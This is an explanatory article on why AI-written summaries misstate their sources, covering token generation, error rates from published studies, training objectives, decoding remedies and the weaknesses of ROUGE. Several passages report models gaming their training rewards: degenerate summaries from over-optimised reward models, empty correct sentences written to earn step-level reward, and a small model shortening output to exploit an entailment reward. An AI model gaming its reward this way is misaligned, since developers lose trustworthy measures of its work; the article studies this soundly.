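# Why fluent AI summaries can misstate their sources, and how often they do

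## What grounded summarisation is, and how a fluent summary can be wrong

Grounded summarisation means summarising a document, called the source, using only what that document supports. The source may be a news article, a meeting transcript or a patient's record. The summary must stay true to the source even where the writer knows more or knows that the source is wrong. The writer is now often a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text.

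People meet such summaries every day, often without having asked for one. A phone condenses a news story into two lines. Meeting software turns an hour of talk into a page of decisions. In some clinics, a program transcribes the consultation and drafts the note that the doctor signs. Many search engines and office assistants use a similar method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents relevant to the user's question and a model writes an answer from them. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, lecture slides from the summer of 2026, lists search plus summarisation as a fast-growing use of these models. People use the short text to avoid reading the long one, so they are badly placed to notice a mistake. Mistakes occur at rates that vary a great deal with the model, the document and the method of counting.

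### Writing one token at a time

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Jurafsky and Martin work through the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network produces a raw score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the result. It stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end.

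Always picking the most probable token gives the same output every time, but the prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore draw a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the raw scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Because the draw is random, the same model can write two different summaries of the same source, one faithful and the other not.

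When the task is a summary, the source and the instruction stand at the front of the text. Call them *x*, and call the tokens of the summary *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The probability of the whole summary is then a product of single steps:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

The source appears in every factor, so it influences every token. But unless a developer adds one, no step in this procedure compares a finished statement with the source and removes the statement if the two disagree.

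A model also draws on what it learned in training, which can conflict with the source. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, give the example of a model that is given a passage about "Paris 2024" but still favours the answer "Tokyo". To measure how much the source influences the model, they compute the next-token probabilities with and without the source and take the distance between the two sets. A small distance means that the source has barely changed what the model would have written.

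The tokens a model has already written also influence the ones that follow. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) call this path dependence. Once the model writes a wrong token, it predicts all later tokens from text that includes it, so an early error can carry forward.

### Four properties of a summary

*OpeNLGauge* (2025), which presents an automatic tool for grading generated text, defines fluency as the formal quality of a summary's individual sentences, or how well formed they are. Coherence is how well those sentences connect into one account. A reader can judge both without consulting the source. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade text, and instructs it not to penalise "false, implausible, or unsupported claims" when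 it scores fluency.

Faithfulness, which many papers call consistency, can only be judged against the source. A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, where a claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check by itself. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test a claim by putting "According to the source" in front of it and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. The source doesn't have to state the claim outright. In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album was released passes the test, although the paragraph never mentions an age.

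A claim that the source does not support is called an inconsistency or, in much of the literature, a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides inconsistencies into two basic kinds, which other researchers have since split more finely. A contradiction, which the paper calls an intrinsic hallucination, misrepresents material from the source. An unsupported addition, or extrinsic hallucination, adds material that the source does not contain.

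Factuality means that a claim is true of the world, whether or not the source states it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, treat faithfulness and factuality as the same check made against different references, the source for faithfulness and the world for factuality. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark this as an error because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might mark it as correct.

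### One source, four summaries

Here is a short news item, invented for the purpose:

> Bergen's port authority closed the Solvik footbridge on Monday after an inspector found cracks in two of its eight steel supports. No one was injured. The authority expects repairs to take six weeks and cost 4 million kroner. Until then, a free shuttle bus will carry pedestrians around the harbour every twenty minutes. Ingrid Dahl, who runs a café beside the bridge, said she had lost half her customers since the closure. The authority has not yet decided whether to compensate local businesses.

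And here are four summaries of it:

- **A.** Bergen's port authority has closed the Solvik footbridge after an inspector found cracks in two of its supports. It has not decided whether to compensate local businesses.
- **B.** Bergen's port authority has closed the Solvik footbridge after an inspector found cracks in two of its supports. It has agreed to compensate local businesses.
- **C.** Bergen's port authority has closed the Solvik footbridge after an inspector found frost damage and cracks in two of its supports. It has not decided whether to compensate local businesses.
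- **D.** The port authority in Bergen, Norway's second-largest city, has closed the Solvik footbridge after an inspector found cracks in two of its supports. It has not decided whether to compensate local businesses.

| Summary | Fluent | Coherent | Faithful | Factual, if the news item is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No: contradiction | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No: unsupported addition | Unknown |
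| D | Yes | Yes | No: unsupported addition | Yes |

Someone who had only the summaries could not tell which were accurate. B is the most harmful of the four for a reader who owns a shop on the harbour. It diverges from A after "It has", where A continues with "not" and B with "agreed". Suppose the model gave "not" a probability of 0.6 and "agreed" 0.2 (these numbers are also invented). A random draw would then pick the wrong word, "agreed", one time in five, and the rest of B would still follow naturally from it.

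The news item doesn't mention frost. The frost in C is a reasonable guess about a Norwegian bridge, and it may even be right, but a reader of C would think the inspector had reported it.

D adds a detail that is true and might help a reader abroad, but the source does not support it. Researchers disagree about whether to count such background as an error. Maynez and colleagues would accept it so long as it is true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) take a similar view in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. Their example is an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

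True additions can be common. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 summaries of BBC articles, all written by BART, a model from 2019. The source supported 67.7% of the details. Another 15.5% were absent from the source but true, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 1.9% misused something in the source. A detail missing from the article was therefore about as likely to be true as to be false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that more than 90% of unsupported additions were erroneous in summaries of articles from the same collection. The two results are not directly comparable, because Maynez and colleagues studied other models and marked passages of text rather than single details. They also found that models with broad prior training had the highest share of true additions,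 and BART is a model of that type.

Real errors can be much cruder than the invented ones. One of the BBC articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In one system's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was the new mayor. Another described Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, as a former mayor. Maynez and colleagues judged every summary in the set to be fluent and on topic.

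Suppose the Bergen newspaper was wrong, and the inspector had found cracks in three supports. Summary A would still be faithful to the article even though it repeats the mistake, and a summary that correctly said "three" would be unfaithful. Faithfulness is therefore different from truth, and a person can check it using only the source, without knowing anything about Bergen or bridges. Rashkin and colleagues make the same distinction. Their test determines whether the source supports a claim, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. Anyone who uses a summary relies on both the accuracy of the source and the faithfulness of the summary, and only the second depends on the model.

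### SummEval: scoring the properties separately

None of these four properties covers what a summary leaves out. A summary of the Bergen item that mentioned only the shuttle bus would be fluent, coherent and faithful, but nearly useless. Researchers use the term relevance for the selection of what matters from the source.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had people score relevance alongside coherence, consistency and fluency. They drew 100 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with human-written highlights, and gathered the summaries that 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 had produced for them. Three experts, all of whom had written on summarisation, and five paid online workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on each property. That came to 12,800 sets of scores. With a simple baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article,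 the collection holds 1,700 summaries from 17 systems, by the count in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021). These are some of the experts' averages:

| Summaries by | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (first three sentences) | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BanditSum | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| GPT-2, with no training on the task | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
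| Humans (the published highlights) | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Of the 17 systems, BanditSum ranked first on consistency and twelfth on coherence. GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, ranked sixteenth on consistency and seventh on coherence. An editor choosing between the two on coherence would have picked GPT-2, which misstated its sources far more often. BanditSum copies whole sentences from the article, while GPT-2 composes its own. Because it copies, BanditSum rarely states anything the article does not, but sentences taken from different paragraphs don't follow well from one another.

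The human highlights scored lower on consistency than 14 of the 17 systems. Many of the highlights contained links and teasers for other stories, which the experts reasonably counted as unsupported.

Individual summaries show the difference between fluency and consistency more clearly than the averages do, since GPT-2 came sixteenth on both. Several systems summarised a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary included the words "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover", and the experts rated it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another ended a sentence with "camera camera camera" but got its facts right, and the experts rated it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency.

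The online workers hardly noticed the difference, giving those two summaries 3.4 and 3.2 for consistency. Across the whole collection, their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that a general impression of quality influenced all four of the workers' scores. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.41 in the first round, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited their disagreements and could see one another's scores, so the clear separation in the table is partly due to that process. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports agreement close to zero when its annotators scored the same four properties. They struggled to tell the properties apart, and the study kept only coherence and consistency.

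## How training rewards a likely story over the source

No step in the writing procedure checks a statement against the source, so a model's faithfulness has to come mostly from its training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of which has no source to be faithful to. It then learns to imitate summaries people have written. After that, developers commonly train it on people's preferences between pairs of outputs and, in newer models, on whether its final answers are correct. Each stage can improve summaries, but none, in its standard form, scores faithfulness separately.

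### Imitating reference summaries

The data for the imitation stage are pairs of a source and a reference summary, which is a summary that a person wrote. For each pair, the developer computes a number called the loss and adjusts the model to lower it. Let *x* again stand for the source and the instruction, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the reference summary. The loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

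The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole reference summary, so lowering the loss makes that summary more probable. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and a token given 0.1 adds 2.30.

Suppose a reference summary of the Bergen news item is 40 tokens long, and one of those tokens is the "six" in "six weeks". Here are three invented models:

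| Model | Probability of "six" | Probability of each other token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.93 |
| Wrong figure | 0.10 | 0.80 | 11.01 |
| Right figure, weaker wording | 0.80 | 0.75 | 11.44 |

The model that would write something other than "six" nine times in ten still has a lower loss than the model that gets the figure right but is slightly worse at predicting the journalist's phrasing.

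The loss does favour the right figure, since the model that is good on both has the lowest loss, and training on enough accurate references should make "six" more likely. But "six" is only one token among forty. If a model had given "take" a probability of 0.1 because it favoured "last", which would mean the same thing, the penalty would also have been 2.30. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) say that imitation falls short partly because the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

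Another reported problem is a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model always continues from the human writer's tokens, but in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to recover from.

The arithmetic follows from the formula, but the claim that this weighting causes many real errors is only an inference. A clean test would compare two models whose training differed only in how heavily the loss counted facts.

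### References that add to their sources

The loss has a more direct effect when the reference itself contains something that the source does not. Suppose that writers add an unsupported detail in a fraction *q* of the references, and that nothing in the source indicates which ones. A model that adds such a detail with probability *p* has an expected loss, for that choice, of

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

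The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, meaning the model adds details as often as the reference summaries do. If three references in four add a detail that isn't in the source, the best model also adds one three times in four, and its loss is 0.56. A cautious model that adds one only once in a hundred summaries has a loss of 3.46, so training pushes it to invent details more often. The model can't learn to find the right detail in the source, because it isn't there. Unless the model already knows the fact, it can only learn what sort of detail usually appears in that position.

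In XSum, the collection of BBC articles that included the story about the London mayor, about three in four summaries contain facts that their source lacks. XSum pairs each of its 226,711 articles with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the article's opening sentence, and the source is everything after it. Journalists often don't repeat the opening sentence's facts later in the article.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine summaries of 500 XSum articles by four systems, along with the BBC's own opening sentences. They counted a summary as inconsistent if all three annotators had marked at least one word of it. These are the percentages of summaries affected:

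| Summaries by | Contradiction | Unsupported addition | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (can copy words from the source) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S (pretrained) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

These figures come from small, older systems that their developers had trained on XSum itself, so they can't be used to estimate a current model's rate. The comparison with the references is still useful because the systems' overall rates are almost the same as the journalists', as the formula would predict.

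The systems contradicted the source in 17% to 20% of summaries, whereas a model that perfectly reproduced the journalists' habits would do so in about 7%. Noisy reference summaries can't explain the difference, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of the document. The systems also seem to have learned to add background without the knowledge needed to do so accurately. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but most of the systems' were not.

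In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a Google language model, to imitate the reference summaries of BBC articles in XSum, and separately to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. They then used an entailment classifier, a model that predicts whether one text follows from another, to check the summaries against their sources. 64% of the XSum model's summaries passed, compared with 94% of the Reddit model's. This fits the idea that models trained on unfaithful references learn to write unfaithful summaries, but Reddit posts also differ from BBC articles in ways that could make them easier to summarise faithfully.

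### The source against stored knowledge

Pretraining leaves a model with many facts and phrases that compete with the source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the model LLaMA a document stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, it answered "Two", which had been correct until late 2022. The same tendency appears in summaries. Given an article on the death of the Irish actor Lally, best known for the soap opera *Glenroe*, one model wrote that "Westminister actor Pat Lally" had died "aged 82". It had filled in the usual parts of an obituary with details that were not in the article.

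Shi and colleagues propose a remedy called context-aware decoding. At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the source and once without it, and raises the tokens that the source makes more likely. Split *x* into the source *c* and the instruction *q*, and write *y*₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens already written. The new probability is proportional to

P(*y*ₜ | *c*, *q*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) × [ P(*y*ₜ | *c*, *q*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) / P(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ]^α

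The ratio in brackets is above 1 for tokens the source supports and below 1 for tokens that would be more likely without the source. α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Given the news item, the invented model gave "not" a probability of 0.6 and "agreed" 0.2 after the words "It has" in the Bergen summary. A single token stands for all other continuations and has the remaining 0.2. Without the news item, the model would give "not" only 0.2 and "agreed" 0.4, since authorities in news stories often agree to things.

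| Next token | With the source | Without it | After correction, α = 0.5 | After correction, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| "agreed" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| anything else | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The chance of telling shopkeepers they will get compensation falls from one in five to about one in nine, or to one in twenty at the stronger setting.

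Shi and colleagues tried the method with α = 0.5 on eight models, and all eight improved on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For LLaMA with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), FactKB, an automatic score of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, also rose. Since only the weight of the source changed, and not the model or the documents, the experiment shows that too little weight on the source causes some of these models' errors.

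It may overstate how many, because LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5 had been, and it started with a higher score on CNN/DailyMail and gained much less, with its larger version going from 90.4 to 93.1.

The correction can also make the right token less likely. Suppose the source and the model's stored knowledge agree, and the right token has a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.95 without it. The ratio of the first to the second is slightly below 1, and at α = 1 the correction lowers the token's probability to 0.81.

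In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) measured this effect on question answering in six newer models. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had memorised. On ordinary passages, it lowered the score by 2.1 points, or by 7.7 at double strength. Their own method makes two separate comparisons, one with a prompt that contains an unrelated passage and another with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage. It raised the score by 7.2 points on the contradictory passages and by 0.8 on the ordinary ones.

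Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of the most common remedy, telling the model to stick to the source. They took the tokens each model had written and checked how much less likely those tokens became when one part of the prompt changed. Swapping the passage for another had about 22 times the effect of reversing the instruction to use it. The instruction mattered mainly where the passage and the memorised fact disagreed. It is worth including, but it had little influence on most of what the models wrote.

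Context-Fidelity Boosting, a simpler method from Zhang and colleagues, adds a bonus to the raw score of every token that occurs in the source. In one version, the bonus grows with the distance between the predictions with and without the source. That version scored 66.9 on FactKB for XSum summaries by Llama 3 8B, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. On CNN/DailyMail the difference was smaller, 97.2 compared with 94.6.

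Three annotators also rated a more selective version on a mix of news summaries and question answers. They gave it 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.12 for informativeness, compared with 3.82 and 3.76 for context-aware decoding, and rated fluency about equal. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these scores with ordinary decoding, so the scores don't show how much any of the methods improves on it.

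When the source contradicted stored knowledge, the bonus did much worse. Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer about 35% of the time with the bonus, 58% with context-aware decoding, and 87% with a variant that adapts its strength to each case. This is probably because the bonus raises the scores of the source's words but doesn't lower the scores of memorised ones. In its simplest form, it also can't distinguish between two words that both occur in the source. The Bergen item mentions "two of its eight steel supports", so a summary that said eight supports had cracked would also get the bonus.

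All these methods need the model's raw scores, so customers cannot use them on a commercial model through an interface that returns only text.

### Training on human preferences

If imitation rewards the wrong thing, developers can instead ask people which summaries are better and train on the answers. Stiennon and colleagues did this at OpenAI with Reddit posts and summaries of up to 48 tokens. Labellers first read two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each to mean. They then read the post and said which summary was better and how sure they were. The guidelines listed six qualities in order of weight, with accuracy to the post third, after essence and clarity and before purpose, concision and style.

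The researchers used more than 64,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a post *x* and a summary *y* a single score *r*(*x*, *y*). If the labeller preferred summary *a* to summary *b*, the reward model's loss is

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) )

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 1 point, for instance, means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers *a*. The researchers then trained the summariser by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model produces whole summaries and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model:

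R = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( P_new(*y* | *x*) / P_imitation(*y* | *x*) )

The reward model gives each summary a single score that covers all six qualities. If a labeller picks a clear summary with a small error over a clumsy one without errors, the model learns to score the clear one higher, but its training data doesn't include the labeller's reason. It also learns any biases the labellers have.

Labellers still rated the preference-trained models' summaries as more accurate than the imitation models'. They also rated them higher for coherence, coverage and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. In one post, a woman had no shifts that week because she had forgotten to give her boss her schedule. The imitation model wrote that she was now "scheduled for the wrong week", which labellers rated 5 out of 7 for accuracy and 7 for coherence. The preference-trained model of the same size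 got the story right. The reward model was also sensitive to gross errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger version scored the original higher 97% of the time.

Roit and colleagues ran their entailment classifier over Stiennon and colleagues' published summaries and found less of an improvement. The classifier passed 94.6% of the preference-trained summaries of Reddit posts, against 94.1% of those from Roit and colleagues' own imitation model. On CNN/DailyMail, the preference-trained model was slightly behind, at 91.5% against 92.5%. The two groups started from different models, and the preference-trained Reddit summaries were about a third longer, which left more room for mistakes. On this evidence, preference training improved faithfulness as the labellers judged it, but it is unclear by how much.

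The experiment also showed that too much training against a reward model can make summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with a progressively weaker penalty for drift. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. A post about a broken fridge was summarized as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summaries of posts about a roommate's rent, old scars and a job search also mention a failed compromise.

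A phrase that recurs whatever the post is about must come from the reward model rather than the posts. So optimising hard against an imperfect score can produce claims the source doesn't support. However, these summaries are barely fluent and obviously poor. Milder optimisation may produce polished inventions in the same way, but that is an inference.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. If a model misreads a passage halfway through but still arrives at the right answer, the reward strengthens the misreading along with the rest of the reasoning.

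In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested small reasoning models on questions about a supplied passage. One of them, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave faithful answers to 67% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its reasoning chains were free of unfaithful sentences. Much of a chain is incidental, so the researchers also checked only the steps that the answer depended on. In 39% of the chains, none of those steps were unfaithful.

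They then used GPT-5.2 to write new questions based on the faulty steps, in cases where the model's original answer was correct. The model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions. The researchers had kept the most damaging of five candidate questions for each case, so 59% is the rate under deliberate attack, not in normal use.

When the researchers trained the model with a reward for correct answers only, its answers became more faithful but its reasoning became less so. They also tried their own method, which rewards individual steps. An automatic checker marks each sentence of the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, and the sentence earns or loses reward only if the final answer is right. The program also cuts the reasoning at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue again from the faithful part before it. Training can then compare two chains of reasoning that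 are identical up to that point.

These are the averages over five sets of questions, where the score for correctness measures word overlap with the right answer:

| Model | Training | Faithful answers (%) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | None added | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| | Answer-only reward | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| | Step-level reward | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None added | 81.3 | 60.2 |
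| | Answer-only reward | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| | Step-level reward | 83.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None added | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| | Answer-only reward | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| | Step-level reward | 91.5 | 73.7 |

The problem is clearest in the last model, where the answer-only reward lowered faithfulness by eight points and left correctness almost unchanged. The DeepSeek model's scores moved in the opposite direction on both measures, so the reward's effect on answers evidently depends on the model.

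The step-level reward did best throughout, but much of its advantage seems to come from the second attempts. Without them, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful 67.2% of the time, hardly better than with no added training. The step-level reward also created its own loophole. Models began to write correct sentences that added nothing new, so Nie and colleagues had to penalize repetition.

These experiments show that rewarding small question-answering models for their final answers can make them less faithful to a supplied text. Nie and colleagues did not test summaries or large models. The result may not apply to summaries, because a summary has no single correct answer to reward.

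### Changing what training rewards

If training causes the errors, changing what it rewards should reduce them. The mildest change is to remove bad reference summaries. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) does this by dropping the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that a summary that is very hard to predict from its source is probably a poor one.

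Roit and colleagues ran a related test. They used their entailment classifier to discard every XSum reference that it judged unsupported, which left 60% of the training set, and trained T5 on the rest. They also trained a version on entailment directly. Starting from the imitation model, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

(1 − *w*) × log P(the source entails *y*) − *w* × log( P_new(*y* | *x*) / P_imitation(*y* | *x*) )

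The first term rewards summaries that the classifier accepts, and the second keeps the model close to its starting point. A larger *w* keeps it closer. Three raters then judged each model's summaries of 100 articles by answering yes or no to each question. They were told to answer no for even a slight fault.

| T5, 11 billion parameters | Supported by the source (%) | Covers what matters (%) | Length in tokens | ROUGE-2 |
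|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates all references | 27.3 | 61.6 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| Imitates filtered references | 31.3 | 61.3 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| Entailment reward, *w* = 0.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| Entailment reward, *w* = 0.1 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| The references themselves | 23.6 | 62.6 | – | – |

Filtering gained four points, which is within the margin of error. This result doesn't rule out noisy references as the cause, because the filter was weak. The classifier accepted 60% of the references, while the raters accepted only 23.6% of the ones they saw. Even if the filter had kept every reference that the raters would have passed, about six in ten of those remaining would still have failed by their standard, so the experiment didn't test the effect of truly clean references.

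The entailment reward had a much larger effect, doubling the share of supported summaries, and 98.7% of them remained easy to understand. The starting model and the articles were the same, but the method of picking tokens also differed. This is the strongest evidence that the training objective causes a large part of the problem, at least for a 2019-era model on a collection with bad references.

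As the summaries improved, they also lost detail. With the weaker constraint, they were 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the model with the stronger constraint, at points in training where the classifier's label had changed, nearly always from unsupported to supported. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced something specific with something broader in 13. For example, it changed "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

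The raters judged that the shorter summaries covered what mattered better than before. The drop in ROUGE is weak evidence of lost information, because a summary that leaves out the references' unsupported details will share fewer words with them. A smaller T5, with 220 million parameters, did exploit the reward, and its summaries ended up about half as long as the references.

This reward cannot remove errors the classifier misses. The classifier passed 95% of the best model's summaries, far more than the raters did. Of the 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article had not mentioned his job. He had been an ambassador, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier passed such details because it had stored the same facts.

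Their reward also arrives only at the end of the summary, so it doesn't identify which tokens were at fault. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) built a checker that can judge an unfinished sentence, and used it while the model was writing, without changing the model's training. For each likely next token, the checker estimates the probability *p* that the text so far, with that token added, could still lead to a supported summary. If *p* is below 0.5, the token's raw score is lowered by adding λ log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is negative. In the Bergen example, if the checker gave "agreed" a *p* of 0.1 and λ were 1, the model's probability of choosing "agreed" would fall from 0.2 to about 0.03.

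With Llama 3 models, the share of summary sentences that a separate automatic checker found supported rose as follows:

| Model size | XSum, before | XSum, after | CNN/DailyMail, before | CNN/DailyMail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 90.8% |

On the smallest model, context-aware decoding reached 70.1% and 75.5%. Content suffered only slightly, with ROUGE falling by less than a point on XSum, and a measure of fluency barely changed. The method increased the largest model's time per XSum summary from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds.

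Because the models' training stayed the same, these results show that the models could already have written many more sentences that were faithful to the source, but ordinary decoding failed to choose them. The results don't show which stage of training was responsible. The gains were smaller for the larger models, which made fewer errors to begin with. Harary and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters. They suggest using the checker as a reward during training, so that each token would get its own feedback.

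## How scores and graders reward fluency

Developers score a model's summaries to check whether a change in training has improved them. They can compare the summaries with reference summaries, ask people or another language model to judge them, or, in question answering, mark each answer right or wrong. Under any of these methods, a misleading output can score higher than a faithful one, and the scores influence which version of the model developers keep and what the next version learns from.

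### Counting shared words

The best-known automatic score is ROUGE, a family of measures from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004). They count the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. Researchers usually combine the two in a number called F1:

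F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an article reports that a company has dismissed 200 people in Leeds, and the reference summary is "The company cut 200 jobs in Leeds". Here are two candidates:

| Summary | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company added 200 jobs in Leeds" | 6 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| "Two hundred Leeds workers were dismissed" | 1 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 0.15 |

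The first summary says the opposite of the source but loses credit for only one word in seven. The second is faithful but shares only "Leeds" with the reference, because "200" and "two hundred" count as different words. ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, gives the first summary 0.67 and the second 0, and neither calculation uses the source.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends using several references, so that a valid paraphrase has more chances to match. Adding a second reference here, "Two hundred people lost jobs in Leeds", helps the faithful summary, but the false one still scores higher whether the program takes the best match or the average. The faithful summary scores 0.46 against the new reference, while the false one scores 0.43 against it and 0.86 against the old one.

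ROUGE can also rank whole systems in the wrong order. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), Goyal, Li and Durrett compared GPT-3, prompted with a one-line instruction, with two models trained on standard summarisation collections. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three readers picked the best and worst summaries. ROUGE needs reference summaries, so the researchers computed it separately, on 500 older articles from each collection. ROUGE-L, the version below, measures the longest sequence of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order.

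| System | CNN: readers' best (%) | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: readers' best (%) | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36 | 31.4 | 20 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8 | 28.5 | 30 | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58 | 24.7 | 57 | 20.6 |

Researchers had generally trusted ROUGE to rank two systems when their scores differed by 5 points or more. In this study, GPT-3 scored 7 points below BRIO on CNN articles and 20 below on BBC articles, yet readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries on both. BRIO and T0 had been trained to imitate the kind of reference summary that ROUGE compares against, while GPT-3, as far as the study's researchers knew, had not.

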